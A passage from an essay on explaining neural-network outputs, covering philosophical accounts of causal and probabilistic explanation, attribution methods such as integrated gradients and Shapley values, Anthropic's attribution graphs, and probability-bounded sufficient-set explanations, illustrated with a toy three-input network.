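This argument is weaker than the one about omitted factors. A fact can follow from the causes and still explain something. The score also follows from the inputs and the formula, yet "the score was positive" explains why the output was 1, though not very informatively. So the argument rests on the claim that chance explains nothing, which a defender of Salmon would deny. It also applies only to complete lists of causes. Someone who reads that Albert died because of the plague, despite the tetracycline, can't tell whether treated patients usually die or hardly ever do. Humphreys can answer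 that this information is for predicting deaths, which he separates from explaining them. But he accepts that judging how much each cause contributed requires knowing how much it changed the chance, so saying whether *a* or *b* mattered more requires some numbers.

### A probability given only the cited factors

One reply to the argument about omitted factors is that an explanation can state the probability of the output given the factors it cites, instead of simply the probability of the output. For example, the statement "if *b* and *c* are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of each other, the probability of output 1 given *a* = 1 is 3/4" leaves out the actual values of *b* and *c*, and it stays true when someone learns them. Similarly, in the case of the smoker's death, a death rate among heavy smokers in a named population can be correct although it ignores the smokestack.

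Humphreys considers a version of this reply in a note. Hempel had held that two different frequencies for the same kind of outcome can both be true, because each is relative to its own reference class. Humphreys agrees that both can be true of their classes, but he says an explanation is about the event itself, so only the probability for that single case matters. He also rejects attaching each probability to a description of the event, because the two probabilities would then be about different things.

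He is right that 3/4 isn't the probability of this particular output, which is 1 without sampling. The argument about omitted factors therefore works against the claim that "the probability of this output was 3/4". But it fails against a statement of how probable output 1 is given *a* = 1 under a declared distribution, because that isn't a claim about the probability of this particular output.

How much such a number explains remains an open question, because it changes with the distribution. If *b* were 1 only a tenth of the time and *c* were 1 nine tenths of the time, the probability given *a* = 1 would be 0.19 instead of 0.75. Both figures are correct, for the same network and input. An advantage of Humphreys's form is that the explanation "because *a* was 1" needs no distribution.

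But omitted factors can still make an explanation of Humphreys's form false. On his account, *a* is a contributing cause only if it raises the score or the chance in every circumstance. One undiscovered circumstance that reverses the effect would make the claim false, and Humphreys admits that we can never be certain there isn't one. If the word "not" sometimes raises a network's rating and sometimes lowers it, then "because of the word 'not'" fails this requirement, although the probability of a high rating given "not" is still well defined under a stated distribution of reviews.

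### Setups, outcomes and chances

Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, agree with Humphreys that chances don't explain chancy events, but they argue that chances explain why a setup explains its outcome. In one of their examples, the setup is the preparation of an atom of bohrium, an element with a half-life of about a minute, and the outcome is the atom's decay 30 seconds later. The atom's chance of decaying within a few hours was almost 1, and on their view this chance explains why the preparation explains the decay.

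Hicks and Wilson have two main arguments for keeping the chance out of the explanation of the decay. The first is that causal explanations connect events. The atom's preparation and its decay each happen at a place and time, but there is no further event of the atom probably decaying. The second is that the chance itself depends on the setup, because it depends on what is in the atom's nucleus. If the chance also explained the decay, the decay would depend on the setup both directly and through the chance. Hicks and Wilson find this implausible, although they admit they have no conclusive argument against philosophers who accept it.

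For a sampled output, the setup is the input together with the network. The probability of 0.62 is part of the answer to a further question, how an input like (1,1,1) can explain a 1. Including it there seems better than leaving it out, because a person who asks how often the network draws a 1 in such cases usually knows the input already and is asking how it bears on the output.

Hicks and Wilson also hold that an explanation of a chancy outcome can only be partial, because a full explanation would guarantee the outcome. The bohrium atom's preparation doesn't guarantee that it decays within a few hours, and no further fact would. They accept that this is partly a choice of words, since we could also call an explanation full if it leaves nothing out. Humphreys calls an explanation complete once it lists every cause, so he can call an explanation complete that they would call partial.

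In ordinary software, almost all of this partiality can be removed. Hicks and Wilson allow for chances that arise when people describe a deterministic system coarsely, and say that the finer description then gives a full explanation. For a pseudorandom draw, the finer description includes the seed. The explanation would have to stay partial only if the system took its random numbers from a truly chancy physical process.

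### What an output depends on

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, gives the argument Humphreys lacked for the claim that chance explains nothing. He allows that probabilities can themselves be explained. In quantum mechanics, a particle can pass through a barrier that it doesn't have enough energy to cross, and physicists can derive the probability of this from the particle's mass and energy and the properties of the barrier. The derivation explains the probability because it shows how the probability would change if the particle had more energy or the barrier were different.

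Woodward requires that some change to the factors an explanation cites would have changed the fact to be explained. He calls such factors difference-makers and his requirement the what-if-things-had-been-different condition. The change has to be an intervention, which roughly means that someone alters the factor directly and lets everything else follow. A barometer reading therefore doesn't explain a storm, since moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather.

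A probability fails the condition when the fact to be explained is a single chancy outcome. Suppose that a radium atom had a certain probability of decaying within an hour, and did decay. If the probability had been higher or lower, the atom might or might not have decayed. So we can't name a change in the probability that would have changed the outcome. Woodward adds that it doesn't seem to make sense to intervene on a probability by itself. We can change a coin's probability of landing heads by changing how its mass is distributed, but we can't change the probability and leave the coin as it was.

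The condition may be too strict, but Woodward shows that almost any factor would meet a weaker one, which requires only that the outcome *might* not have occurred if the factor had been absent. Suppose an atom in Los Angeles decays on a day when it is sunny in Shanghai. If Shanghai had been cloudy, the atom might not have decayed, because its decay was a matter of chance whatever the weather.

Woodward also denies that a very high probability explains an outcome. If someone is puzzled that an ice cube is melting in warm water, telling her that ice cubes in warm water almost certainly melt doesn't help, because she can be just as puzzled about why they all do. She can learn from physics what that high probability depends on, and Woodward thinks this is the whole explanation. His view may be too strict for ordinary questions, since the high probability would answer someone who suspects a trick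 and only wants to know whether the melting was normal. However, that person is asking whether there is anything special to explain, which is a different question from why the ice melts.

Woodward thinks a single chancy event can be explained. For example, untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis if nobody gets paresis without it. The cause doesn't have to make the event certain or even likely, but the event must be one that wouldn't have happened without the cause. This is stricter than Humphreys's view, which only requires the cause to raise the event's chance. The two views give different answers for the example network when it samples.

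Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and outputs 1 if the number is below the calculated chance of 0.62. Whether an input made a difference to the output then depends on the number drawn.

| Number drawn | Output on (1,1,1) | Output if *a* had been 0 | Output if *b* had been 0 | Output if *c* had been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
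| 0.18 to 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all three rows, Humphreys's explanation is that the output was 1 because of *a* and *b*, despite *c*. By Woodward's condition, *a* and *b* each explain the output in the last row, only *a* does in the middle row, and neither does on its own in the first. Among draws that give an output of 1, *a* meets Woodward's condition about 71% of the time and *b* about 39%. Someone who doesn't know the number drawn can't tell which row applies, but she can say that *a* contributed in Humphreys's sense and probably made the difference in Woodward's.

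The table also qualifies the claim that a probability can't make a difference. In this program the 0.62 is a stored number, and a programmer could overwrite it with 0.1 without changing anything else. If the number drawn was 0.3, the output would then change to 0. The stored 0.62 therefore helps explain the output, but only as a threshold in a deterministic calculation, not as the probability of a 1.

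### Networks as mathematical objects

When applied to a network, all of these accounts assume that an input can cause an output. Páez doubted this, on the grounds that a network's operations are mathematical. Buijsman develops the objection further in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. Erasmus and colleagues had described the signals between the parts of the mammogram network as causal interactions. Buijsman accepts that there are causal processes on the computer chip, but he thinks people want to understand the function that the network computes, not these processes. He argues that software is an abstract specification that many machines can carry out, so strictly speaking it contains no causes. On this view, the inputs (1,1,1) mathematically determine the example network's score of 0.5 but do not cause it.

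Buijsman still keeps much of the causal theorists' method. A different input would have given a different output, and this is a kind of dependence whether or not it is causal. He goes through Woodward's four conditions for an intervention on a factor, which must set the factor's value, override whatever else would have set it, affect the result only through that factor, and be independent of other influences on the result. Changing a network's input meets all four when they are stated without the word "cause".

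Buijsman's main difficulty is the direction of explanation. We explain outputs by inputs and never the reverse, but an equation can be read both ways. Some programs find the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output, so "if the output had been 0, the input would have been this" can be as definite as the statement in the usual direction. Buijsman's solution is that any machine running the network has to take in the input before it computes the output, and he is willing to let the direction of explanation rest on this causal order.

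A causal theorist can add that if the causal order in the machine settles the direction of explanation, we may as well say that the explanation is about the machine. In Humphreys's essay, an event is a particular system having or changing a property on a particular occasion. A bank's server rejecting an application on Tuesday morning is such an event, and typing in a different income might have prevented it. Some outputs can only be explained as events in the machine. For example, the 80 texts that Thinking Machines got from one prompt differed because of the load on the server.

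Buijsman could reply that such cases are unusual, and that the bank's explanation should stay the same if the bank moves its software to another server. It should, but causal explanations often ignore what something is made of. The room got warmer because of the heater, whichever company made it. Similarly, Páez complains that nobody can match the events in the electronics to the steps of the calculation, but nobody needs to trace the electronics to find out that changing the input changes the output. To test the steps in between, a programmer can overwrite the stored value of one unit during a run and see what happens.

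Much of Humphreys's form can be kept even if Buijsman is right. Woodward extends his account to non-causal dependence, and checking the example network for invariance required only its formula. Anyone who prefers not to call the inputs causes can call them contributing and counteracting conditions, meaning factors that raised or lowered the score or the chance of the output. On (1,1,1), *a* and *b* are still in one group and *c* is in the other.

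## The view that an explanation divides the output among its inputs or components

The explanation "because of *a* and *b*, despite *c*" correctly identifies which inputs of the example network raised the score and which lowered it, but it doesn't show that *a* counted twice as much as *b*. Sometimes a person wants to know the amounts. For example, a customer whose insurer sets premiums with a neural network might ask how much of her premium comes from one late payment. An attribution method gives each input a number for how much it contributed.

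Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe attribution as assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs. They point out that people blame something for an outcome by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. An attribution method therefore needs a baseline, an input that represents the absence of anything to respond to. For a network that recognises objects, they use a black image. The attributions divide up the difference between the network's outputs on the actual input and on the baseline.

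They mostly wanted attributions for practical work, such as finding faults. In one of their tests, a network predicted whether a molecule would act on a certain protein, and several atoms in the same molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. An atom's neighbours ought to matter, so the researchers examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. A list of causes for and against would not have helped, because the clue was that the attributions were equal.

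Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the idea that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Deep networks are too complicated for that, so Lundberg and Lee look for a simpler model that approximates the network on one input. This model adds a starting value and one number for each feature that is present. They show that six existing methods all give explanations of this form.

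Many different sets of numbers have the same sum. Both papers chose between them by stating conditions, called axioms, that attributions should satisfy, and looking for a method that satisfies all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues had considered using experiments instead, but with every experiment they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the altered data, the network or the attribution method.

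### Integrated gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. In a linear formula like the example network's score, each input's gradient is its weight, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives the input's contribution. In a deep network, the gradient can be zero even when the input affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When *x* is 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so this method calculates a contribution of 0 for *x*, although the output would have been 0 if *x* had been 0.

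Their own method, integrated gradients, uses the gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. If the network computes F, the input is x and the baseline is x′, the attribution to input *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front of it is how far input *i* moves. For the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the result within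 5% of the exact value.

For the example network's score, we can use the baseline (0,0,0). The line from the baseline to (1,1,1) passes through points such as (0.5,0.5,0.5). The network never receives these points as inputs, but its formula still has a value at each of them. Because the formula is linear, its gradients are the same everywhere on the line.

| Input | Distance moved | Average gradient | Attribution |
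|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | 1 |

The total is the score on (1,1,1) minus the score on (0,0,0), which is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. We can do the same for the chance that the system samples a 1. That chance rises by about 0.24 along the line, and the attributions are 0.49, 0.24 and −0.49.

The method does not work for the decision made without sampling. The output jumps from 0 to 1 where the score crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so the gradients are 0 wherever they exist. All three attributions are therefore 0, although the output changed by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions add up correctly only for functions without jumps, so the method is better suited to scores and probabilities.

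Their axioms are:

- **Sensitivity (a).** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- **Sensitivity (b).** A feature that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions are the same, however differently the networks work inside.
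- **Linearity.** If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. This is the summation property.
- **Symmetry.** Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If the two have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

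The path from the baseline to the input does not have to be straight. A program could raise *a* first, then *b* and then *c*, adding up the gradients along the way. For a linear score, this would give the same attributions as the straight path, but for other functions the attributions may differ. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always satisfies the symmetry axiom.

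However, they acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, so their result doesn't show that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, makes a similar point about later results. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but only among a restricted range of methods and paths.

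### Shapley values

Swapping *a* and *b* can change the example network's score, so the symmetry axiom allows them to have attributions of 2 and 1 for the score. But swapping them never changes the network's decision, so a method that satisfies the axiom has to give them equal shares of the decision.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, can divide up a decision. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide what a group has earned among its members. Suppose that someone learns the inputs one at a time. Before she learns any of them, her best prediction of the output is its average over all inputs, and once she knows them all, her prediction is the actual output. Each input gets credit for how much the prediction changes when she learns it. This change depends on which inputs she already knew, so the method takes the average over every possible order. In symbols, the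 attribution to input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain *i*. M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output given the actual values of the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs in S come before *i* and all the others come after it.

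For the example network's decision, the expected output is the probability of output 1, so every v(S) is in the earlier table of probabilities. Three inputs have six possible orders.

| Order | Change from *a* | Change from *b* | Change from *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
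| *c*, *a*, *b* | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

In the second row, for example, the probability starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 when she learns that *a* is 1, falls to 1/2 when she learns that *c* is 1, and rises to 1 when she learns that *b* is 1. Every row adds up to 1/2 because the probability always starts at 1/2 and ends at 1, so the averages 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6 also add up to 1/2. The formula gives the same result for *a*: 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

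The share of −1/6 for *c* comes entirely from the four orders in which she learns *c* before she knows both *a* and *b*. Humphreys's invariance requirement, read strictly, excludes *c* from the explanation of this decision, but Shapley values include it because they also count situations in which *c* makes a difference.

Shapley values can use a single baseline input instead of an average. We find v(S) for the baseline (0,0,0) by setting every input outside S to 0. Using this baseline changes the attributions, and so does dividing up the score instead of the decision.

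| What is divided | Method | Baseline | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Integrated gradients | (0,0,0) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Score | Shapley values | average of all inputs | 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Decision | Shapley values | (0,0,0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Decision | Shapley values | average of all inputs | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

All four rows are correct, so an attribution of 2/3 or 1/3 means little unless the explanation also states the baseline and the quantity it divides.

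Lundberg and Lee prove that, once we choose how to treat features that are left out, Shapley values are the only attributions with three properties. Local accuracy is their name for the summation property. Missingness requires features absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input's effect is at least as large as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

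Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output rises only when the second of the two inputs is raised, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues say that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. This seems right, though it is a surprising concession in a paper that chooses a method by its axioms. Integrated gradients suits a reader who wants to know which input limited the output, while Shapley values suit one who wants to know which inputs the output needed.

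Correlated inputs require another choice. Suppose the example network had a fourth input *d* with a weight of 0, and *d* always had the same value as *a*. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, so learning *d* changes the prediction as much as learning *a* does. On the decision, *a* and *d* would each get about 0.15, although the network ignores *d*. Their paper also allows programs to simplify the calculation by treating inputs as independent, in which case *d* gets 0. This is closer to describing what the network does with its inputs than the conditional version, which describes how informative they are about the output.

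Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because each additional input doubles the number of sets, so programs usually estimate them from a sample of sets. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry about inputs that mix parts of the real input with parts of the baseline, because these mixtures can look very different from anything in the training data.

### What the summation property guarantees

Other attribution methods have the summation property. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, and each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed into it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes a conservation principle under which no relevance is gained or lost between layers, so the pixels' shares add up to the output. DeepLIFT, the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), passes back the difference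 between each unit's value on the input and its value on a reference input. Its attributions therefore add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs.

The property guarantees that the attributions add up to exactly the difference from the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. The 2 for *a* is an amount of score, from which we can subtract the 2 that *c* took away, whereas without the property it would only show that *a* ranked above *b*. The property is also useful for checking a program, because if integrated gradients don't add up to the right total, the program has probably used too few points.

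Requiring the attributions to add up to the output doesn't determine how to divide it. For the example network's score of 1, attributions of 0, 1 and 0 would also add up correctly, although they ignore two of the inputs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes this and says that a good division has to meet other criteria, such as how the shares relate to each pixel's effect on the output.

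Sundararajan and colleagues criticise DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation for breaking implementation invariance. They constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and both methods gave the two networks different attributions. They argue that if training could have produced either network by chance, an explanation shouldn't depend on which one it produced. This is a good objection if the question is how the output depends on the inputs. But explaining how a network arrived at its output requires looking at its implementation, and that explanation can differ between two networks with the same outputs.

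### Attribution graphs

Sundararajan and colleagues say at the end of their paper that they have not addressed either the interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, have tried to describe this logic by attributing an output to parts inside the network.

A language model represents each token of its prompt as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each token separately. An MLP consists of units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of active neurons is hard to understand.

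In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units, called features, reads information at one layer and can add to the output of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Only a small fraction of the features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". The replacement model is the original language model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's in about 50% of tests.

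A replacement model that gives a different output half the time can't explain the original's outputs very well. The researchers therefore adapt it to each prompt, making a local replacement model. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and some scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

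An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge shows the direct effect of one node on another, which is the first node's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. The effects on a feature add up to its total input, so the summation property holds at every step.

A substitute for the example network might learn the weights on *a* and *b* but miss *c*. Its formula would be 2*a* + *b* − 0.5, which gives 2.5 on the input (1,1,1) instead of 0.5. An error node of −2 makes the graph add up to the correct score, but it doesn't show that the −2 came from *c*. The correction also works only for inputs with *c* = 1. On (1,1,0), the real score is 2.5, but the substitute with the same error term gives 0.5. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, a local replacement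 model matches the original only on the input it was built for.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate their method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word lead to features that promote its first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". Attribution to the inputs could have shown that "Digital" mattered, but the graph also shows that it mattered because it supplied the D.

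A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A program prunes it by estimating each node's influence on the output through all paths and removing the nodes and edges with the least influence. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram from the groups they find most interesting. They don't measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise an arithmetic problem.

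### How much of the computation a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a new kind of cross-layer transcoder, defines both. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

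The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If each node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8. But if three such steps separate the tokens from the output, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the influence can be traced back to the tokens.

The completeness score measures the share of the effects, positive and negative, that a graph accounts for without its error nodes. It doesn't measure the completeness axiom, which a graph satisfies however large its errors are. In the imagined substitute that missed *c*, the effects on the output score are 2 from *a*, 1 from *b* and −2 from the error node. These add up correctly, but if we ignore the constant, the completeness score is only 3/5, because the calculation uses absolute values and so counts the −2 as much as the 2.

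For the research model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with their cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is probably so much lower with separate transcoders because the paths are longer. In another comparison, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

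The scores don't show whether the original model works the way its graph suggests. To test this, the researchers changed features inside the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. In one test, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, complete "36+59=". When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

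They also switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. This is good evidence that the graphs show which features matter to which others. The evidence is weaker for long chains of effects. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, the results were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different after that.

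Some of the successful tests were also easy to pass. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, which makes a feature's direct effect on the next one almost certain to match the graph, so only the effects further along really test it. They usually chose the layer where a change had the greatest effect. They also often had to reverse features, or push them even further, to change the output. They suspect this is because their features only partly capture the mechanisms.

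Ameisen and colleagues report several kinds of prompt for which the graphs failed:

- **Attention.** Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model looked there.
- **Errors.** The model refused a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.
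- **Inactive features.** Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. An answer can depend on these features being off, but the graph normally shows only active features.

The problem of inactive features also affects Humphreys's lists. A factor that would have prevented the output but was absent counts as neither a contributing nor a counteracting cause, even though its absence may be what someone needs to know.

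### Later attempts to close the gaps

Researchers have made the most progress on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attention head, a unit that copies information between tokens, draws on a particular token. The head scores each earlier token using the features at that token and at the current one. The researchers divide this score among pairs of features, one from each token, and the shares add up to the score.

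With this method they returned to the prompt about Aunt Sally and explained much more than the original graph had. They found that some heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they reversed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in the input to the heads that mattered most, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

But the method uses different features, whose effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to one prompt. It also explains each token's score, whereas attention depends on how the scores compare. Someone who asks why the model attended to "Sally" and not to another word still has to search by hand for whatever lowered the other word's score.

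Anthropic made it easier for other researchers to work on these problems by releasing free software for drawing attribution graphs of publicly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, now offers a version by the research group OpenMOSS for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that replaces attention as well as the MLPs with more interpretable parts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that takes images as well as text, but still fixes the attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues did.

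Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, to use fewer connections between tokens. To account for 90% of the attribution, the new version needed on average 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than the original. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may not produce its outputs in the same way as the original.

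Progress on error nodes has been slower. The new transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* has a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for separate transcoders with the same number of active features. More than a third of the influence on the output still can't be traced back to the prompt. The sparse-attention researchers report replacement scores above 0.8 for both versions of GPT-2, but scores from different models are hard to compare.

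The replacement score may also be the wrong target. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats it as a measure of how well a transcoder reproduces each MLP's output, and distinguishes this from whether the whole replacement model behaves like the original. The paper gives more weight to behaviour, because a replacement model should be able to explain an output on its own and respond to changes as the original does. It measures behaviour by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities and how often their most probable tokens agree, without correcting the replacement model for each prompt.

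## The view that an explanation is partial and carries a probability bound

An attribution method gives a number to every input, and a photograph can have millions of pixels. Many people would prefer an explanation that names only a few inputs. Humphreys defended such short explanations, but "because *a* was 1" doesn't show how strongly *a* determined the output. A probability-bounded explanation also gives a minimum probability that the output stays the same when the named inputs keep their values and the others vary.

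### Sufficient sets and delta-relevant sets

A set of inputs is sufficient for an output if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. For the example network on (1,1,1), *a* and *b* form a sufficient set, because the score is at least 0.5 when both are 1. All three inputs together are also sufficient, so it makes sense to look for sets that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls these abductive explanations. Each amounts to a rule, such as "if *a* is 1 and *b* is 1, the output is 1".

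Minimal sufficient sets are closely related to the changes that would have reversed the output. On (1,1,1), changing *a* alone or *b* alone would reverse the output, so a sufficient set has to contain both. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, a minimal sufficient set is a minimal selection that includes at least one input from every minimal group of inputs whose change could reverse the output. On (1,1,0), reversing the output takes a change to two inputs, and any two will do, so there are three minimal sufficient sets, one for each pair.

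Sufficient sets can be too large to be useful, because even a very unusual arrangement of the remaining inputs counts against a set if it changes the output. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, therefore allow some exceptions. For a network f and an input x, a set S of inputs is δ-relevant (delta-relevant) if

P(f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

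where y is an input drawn at random. They assume that each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. With δ = 1, the δ-relevant sets are the sufficient sets.

With a probability bound of 0.75, "*a* was 1" is enough to explain the example network's output on (1,1,1), and so is "*b* was 1". Any higher bound, up to 1, requires both.

SHAP uses the same probabilities to divide the decision among all the inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues instead look for a small group of inputs that by itself makes the output probable enough.

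Like Hempel's model, the definition requires the output to be highly probable given the facts cited. Looking for the smallest set removes irrelevant facts such as the vitamin C, because the recovery is just as probable without them. But the smallest set can be empty. The example network outputs 1 with probability 0.5 when no inputs are fixed, so with a bound of 0.5 the explanation wouldn't name any inputs.

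### When fixing another input lowers the probability

Adding an input to a sufficient set always gives another sufficient set, but the probability of the output can fall or rise as more inputs are fixed. For the example network on (1,1,1), the probability of output 1 is 3/4 with *a* fixed, falls to 1/2 when *c* is fixed too, and rises to 1 when *b* is added. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues explain that the probability is the number of inputs that match the fixed values and get the same output, divided by the number of all inputs that match the fixed values. Fixing another value can reduce both numbers. Fixing *c* at 1 lowers the probability here because two of the three inputs that gave output 1 had *c* = 0.

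This complicates the search for small sets. To find a minimal sufficient set, a program can start with all the inputs and try removing each in turn, putting it back if the rest aren't sufficient. One pass is enough, because an input that the program couldn't remove from a larger set can't be removed from a smaller one either.

With a probability bound, a single pass can return more than the bound requires. Suppose the bound is 0.75 and the program tries removing *a*, *b* and *c* in that order. Without *a*, the probability is 1/2, so the program keeps *a*, and it keeps *b* for the same reason. Without *c*, the probability is 1, so it removes *c*. The program returns *a* and *b*, although either one alone would have met the bound, because it tested both while *c* was still in the set and lowering the probability. A second pass would remove *a* and return only *b*.

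Izza and colleagues use a one-pass program like this in their 2022 paper. For one type of model, they start it from a minimal sufficient set, which would avoid the problem here because *c* would never be in the set.

Even repeated passes guarantee only that no single input can be removed, a property called local minimality. It might still be possible to remove two inputs together. For example, a network might rate a film review as positive if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither, and as negative if it contains only one. Suppose each word appears independently in a fifth of reviews. For a review that contains both, the probability of a positive rating is 1 with both words fixed, 0.2 with one fixed and 0.68 with neither fixed. If the bound is 0.6, the program can't remove either word alone, but it could remove both.

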